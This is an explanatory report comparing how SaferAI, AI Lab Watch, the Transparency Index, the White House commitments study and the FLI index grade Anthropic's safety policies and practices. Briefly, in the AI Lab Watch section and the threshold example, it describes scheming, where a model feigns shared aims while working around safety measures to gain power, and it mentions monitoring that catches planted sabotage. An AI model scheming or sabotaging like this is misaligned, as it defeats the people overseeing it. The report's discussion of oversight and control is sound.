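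But SaferAI stopped giving credit for research papers and system cards between those two rounds. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish a lot of safety research, and both scored lower than in the first round. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind went from about twice Meta's score to slightly below it, and complained that SaferAI had not considered all of its safety work. The fall from 2.2 to 1.9 is therefore the only drop in the series that SaferAI clearly tied to a change in Anthropic's policy.

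The latest drop, from 35% to 34%, probably had little to do with the policy. Semafor reported that the July 2025 ratings covered frameworks published that year. For Anthropic, that means version 2.1 or 2.2, which differ little apart from the narrower rule on insider threats.

SaferAI's marks can change even when a company's policy doesn't. Between mid-2025 and the March 2026 study, its mark for OpenAI's risk identification rose from 27% to 32%, while Anthropic's fell from 28% to 26%, leaving Anthropic six points behind. Neither company had made a relevant change to its policy in that time. OpenAI's framework dates from April 15, 2025, and the Future of Life Institute still listed that version as current in its evidence for the Summer 2026 index.

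Several marks within the dimension changed, with some rising and others falling. In mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each received 10% for explaining which risks they left out, and both later received more. Their marks for risk modelling fell. The Future of Life Institute's table implies that these were about 40% for Anthropic and 36% for OpenAI in mid-2025, but neither company got more than 29% in the later study.

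Stelling and colleagues describe a process that could produce such shifts. When a company updated its framework during their assessment, they re-marked the affected criteria and then reviewed the other companies' marks for consistency. They also acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp. Anthropic's one-point lead is smaller than the changes this kind of review can cause, so SaferAI's results are better read as a tie between Anthropic and OpenAI, well ahead of the other ten companies.

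### Version 3 and the July 2026 update

The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. By then, Anthropic had been using version 3 of its policy for about five months. SaferAI may have scored version 3 in that update, but searches up to early December 2026 found no score for it.

The 34% is not a substitute for the missing score, because Anthropic rewrote the policy completely. Some of the changes would probably lower its score under SaferAI's method. SaferAI wants companies to specify safeguards in advance, but Anthropic no longer uses its AI Safety Levels to define what future models will need. SaferAI also scored version 2.2's promise to pause at 50%, tied for the highest of any company, and Anthropic has since weakened that promise.

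Other changes would probably raise Anthropic's score. Anthropic must now discuss in its regular Risk Reports how its models could cause harm, which is close to what SaferAI means by risk modelling. Its threshold for models that speed up AI research now has a partly quantitative definition, and SaferAI gives credit for measurable thresholds. Anthropic has also added rules for outside review of its Risk Reports. Working out the net effect would require scoring all 65 criteria again.

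The result would also depend on which document SaferAI graded. In December 2025, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage, which is nearly the same definition as in California's SB 53. Stelling and colleagues knew of this document but chose to grade version 2.2 of the RSP, which they considered more comprehensive.

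That choice may matter more for version 3. Version 3.2 of the RSP has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, according to evidence sheets from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and SaferAI looks for both when it marks a company's coverage of known risks. The framework's figures for deaths and damage resemble those that earned xAI 50% for risk tolerance, where Anthropic got 25% at most. If SaferAI graded only the RSP again, Anthropic would get no credit for this coverage or these figures. FLI's reviewers had evidence from both documents when they raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks in July 2026, so their grade is a poor guide to how SaferAI would score the RSP alone.

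## What did AI Lab Watch and other assessments find, and where was Anthropic not first?

SaferAI scores what companies have promised, while Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch mostly scored what they were doing. Anthropic came first on both. Its AI Lab Watch score in July 2025 was 27%, compared with 21% for Google DeepMind and 17% for OpenAI. Anthropic ranked lower in two university-led studies, coming fourth in an index of how much AI developers disclose and second in an assessment of whether companies had kept their promises to the White House.

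### AI Lab Watch

In his 2024 launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman called the site a beta and asked for feedback. For the rebuilt version of May 2025, he grouped his criteria into seven categories and weighted both the criteria and the categories by how much they currently mattered for safety and how informative they were. An important practice can therefore count for little if outsiders can learn almost nothing about it.

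These were the scores on July 13, 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
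| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

Meta got 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

Anthropic earned about 21 of its 27 points in two categories, risk assessment and safety research. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, human uplift trials, and preparations for checking whether models will behave well when the stakes are high. Companies earn safety research points by studying extreme risks, publishing the results so that other developers can use them, mentoring outside researchers, and giving those researchers deep access to models.

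Google DeepMind led in three categories. One was scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working around safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to prepare to catch some scheming models and to be able to use a possibly scheming model safely, especially internally. Another was security strong enough to stop the world's most capable hacking organisations from stealing a model. Google DeepMind's leads in these two categories, 8% to 3% and 5% to 3%, mean very little because no company had done much in either.

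The gap in planning is larger. Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI zero. This category covers whether a company has planned for dangerous abilities arriving soon and for safety turning out to be hard, and how it would use its own AI to make the world safer. But planning has the lowest weight of the seven categories, so the gap took less than one point off Anthropic's overall lead.

Anthropic's lead on AI Lab Watch is much more robust than its lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings. If all seven categories had equal weight, Anthropic would score 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. The three categories that Google DeepMind leads make up 39% of the total weight, and they would need to make up about 73% for it to overtake Anthropic.

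The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls". Readers of his launch announcement disagreed about whether he should publish numbers. One of the site's designers told him the numbers helped people find the interesting material, which was usually where scores varied most or were unusually high or low. Another reader called it silly to score companies "based on guesswork" and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, which nobody in the thread had answered three months later.

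Stein-Perlman's list of criteria is not exhaustive, and he says some important things are hard to measure. A company that scored 100% could therefore still be unsafe, and Anthropic's 27% doesn't mean it had done about a quarter of what safety requires. The score is useful for comparing Anthropic with the other six companies and for finding the written evidence behind each mark.

Alongside the scorecard, Stein-Perlman started a second site that examined companies' tests for dangerous abilities. In *I made a new safety scorecard*, he described it as roughly the only analysis of its kind that he knew of. He also published an article titled "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims". Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment was the best mark of any company, but it came from a grader who thought the industry's test reports were generally unconvincing.

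Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores don't cover anything later, though he said he might return to it or hand it to someone else. By then he had raised Anthropic's marks from 68% to 70% for research and from 12% to 14% for misuse prevention, and lowered Google DeepMind's from 56% to 52% for research. If the weights and the remaining marks stayed the same, the final totals were about 28% for Anthropic, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for OpenAI.

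### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A Stanford-led team publishes an index of how much the developers of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) tell the public. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to get developers to share more. A company can earn one point for each of 100 pieces of information, such as the size of its training data or the results of its risk tests. It gets the point for disclosing a test result even if the result is alarming, so the index doesn't measure safety directly.

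| Edition | Anthropic | Average | Top score | Anthropic's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 36 | 37 | 54 | 6th of 10 |
| May 2024 | 51 | 58 | 85 | 6th of the 9 companies scored again in 2025 |
| December 2025 | 46 | 41 | 95 | 4th of 13 |

Nearly every company scored poorly at first. Lazzaro (2023) reported low grades for both Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs*. Scores rose in 2024, largely because the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, where they disclosed information they had not published before.

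Anthropic scored 46 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), five points lower than in the previous one. (One sentence in the paper gives 43, but the rest of its figures fit 46.) Anthropic still rose in the ranking because some companies that had been ahead of it fell much further, including Meta, from 60 to 31, and Mistral, from 55 to 18.

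The five-point fall is weak evidence that Anthropic became more secretive. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, changed another 36 and made several of them stricter. Anthropic also didn't write its own report this time, so the researchers compiled one from public sources. They did the same for five other companies, all of which scored lower than Anthropic. On average, the researchers' reports scored about half as high as those written by companies. A company writing its own report can include facts that aren't public. Anthropic's staff discussed the draft scores at length with the researchers, which probably recovered some of the points lost by not writing a report.

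Anthropic lost the most points on training data, computing power and other inputs to its models, where it got three out of 34. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which gives the reasons for each mark, credits Anthropic with three disclosures about data: the ways it acquires data, the name of its web crawler and how website owners can block it, and how it tells users that it may train on their conversations.

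Anthropic would not name its main sources of public, licensed or synthetic (AI-generated) data. It also withheld the size and language mix of its training data. For licensed data, it added that disclosure wouldn't necessarily make development more responsible. It described welfare standards for the contractors who produce training data but didn't say what they earn. It mentioned removing duplicates and classifying material as part of data cleaning, but Stanford CRFM gave no point because the list might be incomplete.

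Anthropic scored zero on computing power. It did not disclose how much it used to train Claude 4, how much energy the training took, or who provided the computers, though nine of the 13 companies disclosed who provided theirs. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same answer, that the information was proprietary and it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property.

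Other companies have similar reasons not to disclose this information. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from saying what data they trained their models on, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. But they note that IBM earned every point for inputs, so at least some companies can disclose it.

Anthropic did much better on subjects closer to safety. It was one of four companies that tested a model's risks before release and published the results at the time, and one of three that published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. It earned full marks for its rules on acceptable use and model behavior. Wan and colleagues also call it a leader in publishing data on how people use its models. Outside the inputs category, it got 43 of 66 points.

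IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) scored higher than Anthropic. All three sell mainly to businesses, which have more use for this kind of information than consumers do. None of them appears in the AI Safety Index or on AI Lab Watch. IBM estimates that its flagship model cost about $10 million to build, so the company probably has fewer valuable secrets to protect than a frontier developer. Anthropic scored higher than Google (41), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). It disclosed more than OpenAI, and left out only two things that OpenAI disclosed: the terms of its payments for reports of flaws and how it handles requests to delete training data.

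Anthropic was the most open of the leading developers the index covered, but it withheld more than half of what the researchers asked for.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined later. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies followed through. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they did.

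The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company got a point if they found enough evidence in documents it had published by the end of 2024. They didn't count press reports or leaks. A zero can therefore mean that the company did nothing or that it didn't publish enough evidence of what it did.

OpenAI came first with 25 points (83.3%), Anthropic second with 24 (80.0%) and Google third with 23 (76.7%). The average was 53%. These are Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores for each commitment:

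| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) | 100% | 100% |
| Sharing information with governments and companies | 100% | 100% |
| Securing model weights | 67% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 100% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 50% | 75% |
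| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 0% | 67% |

Three of the six points Anthropic missed were for the commitment on society's greatest challenges, which covers using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, preparing students and workers for AI, and helping citizens understand the technology. Wang and colleagues found no company that met the last of these. The other three points were for giving trust and safety teams enough authority or resources, advancing privacy, and letting only staff who need it access model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

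Without the commitment on society's greatest challenges, Anthropic would have come first, with 24 of 27 points to OpenAI's 23. That commitment has less to do with preventing harm than the other seven do. The study therefore gives Anthropic a slight edge on safety alone, though a single point in either direction is weak evidence. The two people who scored each indicator initially disagreed on about a quarter of the marks, and the whole research team settled those cases by discussion.

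Anthropic also got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, because Claude produces text and Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies that didn't make audio or image models. This didn't affect the order at the top, because OpenAI and Google got full marks for labelling too.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had tested their models for every type of risk named in the commitments, including biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. They were also the only companies credited with sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its public commitments beside what it has done about each, and recommended that other major developers do the same.

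### Two assessments from 2026

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against a set of high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the companies followed the practices to varying degrees. The researchers called for better documentation and stronger controls, including in how companies assess risks and manage models after release. eWeek gives no scores or ranking, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic did better than the other three.

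In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards graded developers' safeguards for AI used inside the company, and Anthropic and OpenAI tied at C+.

### Which questions Anthropic tends to win

Anthropic tends to come first when graders assess the safety work a company has done and written up. It scored highest for safety research on AI Lab Watch, and it has usually led on governance in the other two main scorecards. It also does well when graders look for an organised process. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought it did particularly well on responsible capability scaling, the practice of strengthening safeguards as models become more capable.

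Anthropic does worse on specifying how much risk it would accept. In the SaferAI marks in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), it scored 7% for setting a risk tolerance, behind Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which scored 57%. xAI gives specific figures for deaths and damage that outsiders can check, though these are weak evidence of how careful it is in practice. Anthropic also does worse on commercially sensitive facts about how it builds its models, and in the White House study it scored zero for work on social problems outside AI safety.

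Testing for dangerous abilities used to be a clearer strength for Anthropic, which led OpenAI by 12 points in this area on AI Lab Watch in 2025. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) put OpenAI narrowly ahead because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with a more varied group of outside testers.

Graders disagree about which company is best prepared for much more capable AI. Stein-Perlman put Google DeepMind ahead of Anthropic on planning, while the Future of Life Institute's panel put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind on existential safety. Both gave all three companies low marks.

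## Which policies and practices put Anthropic ahead?

Anthropic leads SaferAI's scorecard mainly because of its governance rules, which cover who oversees its decisions, when it must test its models and how employees can report problems. Its lead in the AI Safety Index also reflects how its models behave and how much it publishes.

Some of these features restrict Anthropic, such as a rule that it must retest its models every six months. Others, such as publishing the results, only inform outsiders, because Anthropic could publish an alarming result and release the model anyway.

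### Where the SaferAI points come from

Stelling and colleagues publish the weight of every criterion, so readers can work out how much each mark adds to a company's overall score. These are the results for seven high-scoring features of version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, compared with OpenAI, which finished one point behind:

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Points added to Anthropic's lead | In version 3.4 |
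|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust as a second oversight body | 75% | 0% | 1.9 | Mostly stronger |
| Testing at fixed intervals | 100% | 0% | 1.3 | Kept in part |
| Safe ways for employees to raise concerns | 90% | 10% | 0.7 | Stronger |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | 75% | 0% | 0.6 | Kept |
| Sharing information with governments and other companies | 90% | 10% | 0.3 | Main promises gone |
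| Disclosing test results | 77% | 64% | 0.2 | Replaced by Risk Reports |
| Yearly outside compliance review | 75% | 75% | 0 | Kept |

These features add almost five points to Anthropic's lead. OpenAI makes up most of that difference because it scores higher on identifying and analysing risks and has some strong oversight bodies of its own.

About 90% of the gain comes from features that restrict the company, namely the Trust, the testing schedule, the employee protections and the officer. The two kinds of disclosure together add only half a point. Nearly all the restrictions are procedural. They determine who takes part in a decision, who is told about it and when testing happens, but none sets a level of danger at which Anthropic must stop.

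The best-known features also add less to Anthropic's overall score than their high marks suggest. For example, SaferAI gives the risk officer criterion less than 1% of the total weight, so Anthropic's 75% on it contributed only 0.6 of its 34 points.

The marks above come from the study's appendix, but two of OpenAI's marks are different in the main text. The main text lists 50% for outside reviews, which would widen Anthropic's lead by 0.6 points, and 25% for protecting employees who raise concerns, which would narrow it by 0.1 points.

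### A timetable for testing

Anthropic scored 100% for how often it tests its models, the only perfect mark in SaferAI's study. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required a full round of tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of improvements to a model following its main training. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with growth in the efficiency of training methods, so doubling both would be a fourfold increase and require new tests.

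The two triggers cover different dangers. A large training run could make a model suddenly more capable, while new tools and techniques could slowly make an existing model more dangerous.

Naver, the South Korean internet company, scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Microsoft got 75% for a six-month schedule. Seven companies got 10% or less, including Google DeepMind with 10% and OpenAI with zero. OpenAI scored 90% to Anthropic's 75% on a related criterion, explaining how its tests would draw out everything a model can do.

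A precise testing schedule makes a missed deadline easy to spot. In October 2024, Anthropic reported finishing its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline then in force. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic then extended the interval between tests to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work. That may well have been the right decision, since one careful test can be worth more than two hasty ones. It also shows how limited the restriction is, because Anthropic can change the deadline it has to meet.

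Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than using a compute trigger. Each report must include test results for every model it covers. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

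The calendar is at least as strict as before, but Anthropic now decides what counts as "significantly" more capable or risky. If SaferAI graded this like Microsoft's schedule, Anthropic's mark would drop from 100% to 75% and its overall score by 0.3 points.

### The officer and the Trust

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy, and GovAI notes that the promise stayed in every version up to 2.2. It is still in version 3.4. No other company scored above 25% for having an executive in charge of risk. G42 and Cohere got 25% for giving a similar role to another executive, and the other nine got zero, though the study's appendix also lists Microsoft at 25%.

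Stelling and colleagues held back full marks because they couldn't tell whether the officer's role was to make decisions (what risk managers call the "first line") or to advise and challenge the people who make them (the "second line"). An officer who shares responsibility for a decision is poorly placed to challenge it.

In version 3.4, the officer looks more like a decision-maker, sharing the final say on models with the chief executive and using judgment to interpret the policy. This includes someone responsible for safety in the final decision, but it doesn't provide an independent check.

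The Long-Term Benefit Trust is closer to an independent check because it is outside Anthropic's management. Ten of the twelve companies scored zero on whether they have an oversight body beyond the board of directors. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic sent the Trust reports on models' abilities and safeguards, and told the Trust about a decision to release a model before acting on that decision. But the policy gave the Trust no power to reverse the decision.

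OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI scored 90% for that committee, while Anthropic scored 25% because its board has no committee devoted to risk. SaferAI gives the two kinds of oversight equal weight, so the committee offsets most of Anthropic's gain from the Trust. Anthropic leads on oversight as a whole by only 50% to 45%, which is worth a quarter of a point in the overall score.

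OpenAI also offsets the advantage Anthropic gets from its officer with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews evidence on risk and recommends what to do. OpenAI scored 90% for the group, while Anthropic scored 10% for its nearest equivalent. However, OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the group.

Since version 2.2, the Trust has gained a veto over Risk Reports that rely heavily on the risks competitors already pose. In April 2026, it also gained powers over outside reviews.

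The Trust has no veto over other decisions. The officer and chief executive must tell the board and the Trust "promptly" after approving a Risk Report, but Anthropic no longer promises to tell the Trust before acting.

### Protection for employees who raise concerns

SaferAI gave Anthropic 90% for making it safe for employees to report problems. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, employees could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches of the policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to take complaints about the officer to the board.

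Non-disparagement agreements bar people from criticising a company. Anthropic also promised not to use them in ways that could discourage current employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns in public. Stelling and colleagues did not find this promise in any other company's framework.

Anthropic scored 90% for its protections for whistleblowers (employees who report wrongdoing), and the study's appendix gives G42 the same score. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored poorly because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

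Anthropic has since given employees a choice of people to report to, including at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer. It must now investigate each report, update the board every quarter and promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. In March 2026, it published an updated reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might break the rules.

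These protections also support the Risk Reports. Anthropic must give the full version of each report to at least 200 employees, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, it had to share the full version with all staff with regular security clearance. It narrowed the rule because some information relevant to its risk assessments is highly sensitive. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions.

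### What outside reviewers may judge

About once a year, Anthropic hires an outside organisation to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. It scored 75% for this, behind G42 at 90%. G42 promised annual outside audits of its compliance and said it would seek expert advice on its tests and safeguards. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each got 10%.

In version 3.4, the annual review still covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could find that Anthropic published a Risk Report late or skipped a required approval, but would not be responsible for judging whether the report underestimates the danger of a biological attack.

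Version 3 adds a review that does cover such questions. Outside experts read a Risk Report, judge its evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risks. They also comment on whether Anthropic was right to withhold information from the public version.

Reviewers must know a lot about testing for dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. Those people also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic says reviewers should not depend entirely on continued work with AI companies like itself, because that would give them a reason to be lenient.

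Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and may remove only what it has to for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct during the review. SaferAI looked for a similar promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and found it at none of the twelve companies.

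The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed external review of Risk Reports among the strengths of Anthropic's framework in the Summer 2026 edition of its index, along with the officer and the annual compliance check. But Anthropic has to commission an external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't properly assess its conclusions. Otherwise, it has promised only to "work toward" making these reviews a regular practice, which it calls an experiment.

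A critical review also can't stop a release. Anthropic may already have made its decision by the time the reviewers publish, though it hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. The new reviews therefore mainly inform outsiders. They could still influence the company, since it would be embarrassing to release a model that respected experts had publicly called unsafe.

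### Sharing test results

Anthropic's 77% for disclosing test results combines 90% for sharing them with the right people and zero on whether it had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. It had committed to giving summaries to the public and its staff, and to sharing results with governments, its board and the Trust. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, while Google DeepMind got 43% for "aiming" to inform governments in some cases.

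In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its second AI Safety Level. It said it would share worrying findings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with groups such as government AI safety institutes. These promises earned it 90% on a separate criterion for sharing information.

Neither promise appears in version 3.4. Anthropic does say it will identify the most worrying ways its models could help develop new biological or chemical weapons, and share its policy recommendations with policymakers, if it has models capable of this. SaferAI would probably lower the mark, but the criterion has so little weight that even a zero would take only 0.4 points off Anthropic's overall score.

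The Risk Reports also benefit the public in other ways. Besides describing the dangers, Anthropic must say how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and disclose each redaction. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for future safety work, which the company can change. Anthropic says it had already met two of them by April 2026.

### What the AI Safety Index credited

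FLI's reviewers have credited a different set of features, some of which have lasted longer than others.

| Feature | Edition that credited it | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human uplift trial on the flagship model | Summer 2025 | No company ran one |
| Published system prompts | Summer 2025 | Still credited |
| Support for AI safety laws | Summer 2025 | Still credited |
| Completing FLI's survey | Winter 2025 | Still credited |
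| Published whistleblower policy | Summer 2026 | Newly credited |
| External review of Risk Reports | Summer 2026 | Newly credited |

The human uplift trial is the clearest loss. In a biology trial, researchers might ask two groups of people to plan the same dangerous task but give only one group access to the model. Comparing the results shows directly whether the model makes people more capable, which testing the model alone can't do. One reviewer in 2026 called the absence of such trials across the industry "a big threat vector".

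Another reviewer praised Anthropic's tests of whether models can do AI research on their own, scheme against their developers or otherwise pursue the wrong goals.

Anthropic has remained open about how it steers its models. By 2026, it was the only one of the nine companies to publish both its system prompts and a behaviour specification, which describes how a model should act and why. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. OpenAI publishes a specification but not its prompts, and xAI has released some prompts but no specification. The other six companies publish neither.

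The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Reviewers liked the leading companies' anonymous reporting channels and their coverage of concerns specific to AI. But even the best companies scored zero or close to it on their rules for investigating complaints and checking that the system works.

Anthropic got a B for governance, while OpenAI got a C. Company structure and past conduct may each explain part of the gap. Reviewers said the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies, but made no such complaint about Anthropic.

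Reviewers called Anthropic's role in AI legislation generally positive. They criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, for reversing its position on Illinois legislation within a month, and for its connection to the political fund Leading the Future. They described Google DeepMind as "largely uncooperative on policy".

How its models behave is one of two Anthropic strengths that neither restrict the company nor inform outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI did best on the safety benchmarks in 2026, though reviewers warned that passing them showed only "basic functionality". Reviewers also praised Anthropic for firm limits on uses such as domestic surveillance.

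Safety research is the other practice that puts Anthropic ahead. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the other companies on existential safety only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI tied in this category with a D+.

### How much of the index lead comes from openness

FLI doesn't publish scores for individual indicators, so its domain grades show only roughly where Anthropic's lead comes from. In Summer 2026, Anthropic's leads over OpenAI across the six domains, minus its deficits, totaled about 2.3 grade points.

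| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Possible gap in points | Share of the net lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance & Accountability | B | C | 0.7 to 1.3 | 31% to 57% |
| Information Sharing | B+ | B- | 0.3 to 1.0 | 13% to 44% |
| Current Harms | B- | C | 0.4 to 1.0 | 18% to 44% |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | C+ | 0 to 0.7 | 0% to 31% |

The ranges are wide because each letter grade covers a range of scores. Information Sharing is mostly about disclosure, and one of the four governance indicators covers whether the public can read a company's whistleblowing policy. If we take the middle of each range and count a quarter of the governance gap as disclosure, then disclosure accounts for about a third to two-fifths of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The rest comes from the company's structure and rules, its treatment of employees, and its models' behavior and use.

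## What has kept Anthropic's grades low?

Anthropic loses marks mainly because it hasn't said in measurable terms how much risk it will accept, and because graders see no adequate plan for controlling AI much more capable than today's. The first problem lowers its ratings most at SaferAI, and the second at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The table compares Anthropic's results with full marks, meaning 100% from SaferAI and an A in every domain from FLI.

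| Scorecard | Area | Anthropic's result | Share of its lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 30% |
| | Risk identification | 26% | 28% |
| | Risk treatment | 41% | 22% |
| | Risk governance | 49% | 19% |
| FLI | Existential Safety | D+ | 29% to 34% |
| | Risk Assessment | C+ | 16% to 21% |
| | Current Harms | B- | 12% to 16% |
| | Safety Frameworks | B- | 12% to 16% |
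| | Governance & Accountability | B | 9% to 12% |
| | Information Sharing | B+ | 4% to 9% |

The FLI shares are ranges because each letter covers a range of scores.

In Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic restore its pause commitment, replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, treat prevention as seriously as detection, and strengthen its safeguards for military use.

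### No stated limit on risk

Stelling and colleagues want a company to state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but gave no figure for what was acceptable.

A company without a stated limit still accepts some amount of risk, but outsiders have to guess the amount from the safeguards it chooses. They also can't tell if Anthropic's idea of "acceptable" risk changes, whereas they could see a change to a stated limit. If Anthropic promised to keep the yearly chance of a disaster below 1 in 10,000 and later changed this to 1 in 1,000, it would clearly be allowing ten times as much risk.

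Version 3.0 didn't fix this. It describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence, and gives no probability. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework gives figures for deaths and damage, but these only describe severity. A reader still can't tell whether Anthropic would accept a 1% or a 0.001% chance of such an event.

### A threshold in words and in numbers

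Most of Anthropic's capability thresholds are also qualitative. One threshold in version 2.2 covered models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. The right-hand column below shows how Anthropic could have made that threshold measurable, with figures invented for illustration.

| Part of the rule | Version 2.2 | A measurable version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | The model completes, without help, 80 of 100 research tasks that new Anthropic researchers have already finished |
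| Required protection | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Monitoring catches at least 95% of the sabotage attempts that testers plant in Anthropic's internal systems |

An outsider who saw the test results could use the measurable version to tell whether Anthropic had to act and whether it had done enough, while the original wording leaves room for honest people to disagree on both.

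Numerical thresholds have drawbacks too. A model might pass 80 tasks and still be useless as a researcher, or fail them and be dangerous in some other way. Anthropic's first policy had more figures, including a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped them in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early.

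Version 3.0 replaced the junior-researcher threshold with a partly numerical one, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Applying it still depends heavily on judgment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.7 was below this threshold because it had seen no sustained doubling in the rate at which its models were improving, and because its Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from conversations with employees and observation of their work, that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers.

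Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but it kept its ASL-3 protections in place. A vague threshold does much less harm when the company has the safeguards ready and errs on the side of using them than when the next safeguard is expensive or doesn't exist yet.

### Undefined safeguards and unlisted risks

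Version 2.2 had this problem with ASL-4, the tier of safeguards above ASL-3. Anthropic promised to meet ASL-4 standards once its models became dangerous enough, but GovAI notes that the company never clearly defined those standards. Outsiders therefore could not check whether Anthropic was on track to meet them.

SaferAI marks Anthropic down for this because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, leaving little time to design protections. In March 2025, Anthropic had already dropped a related promise, which it considered unnecessarily complex, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In version 3.0 it went further and stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead.

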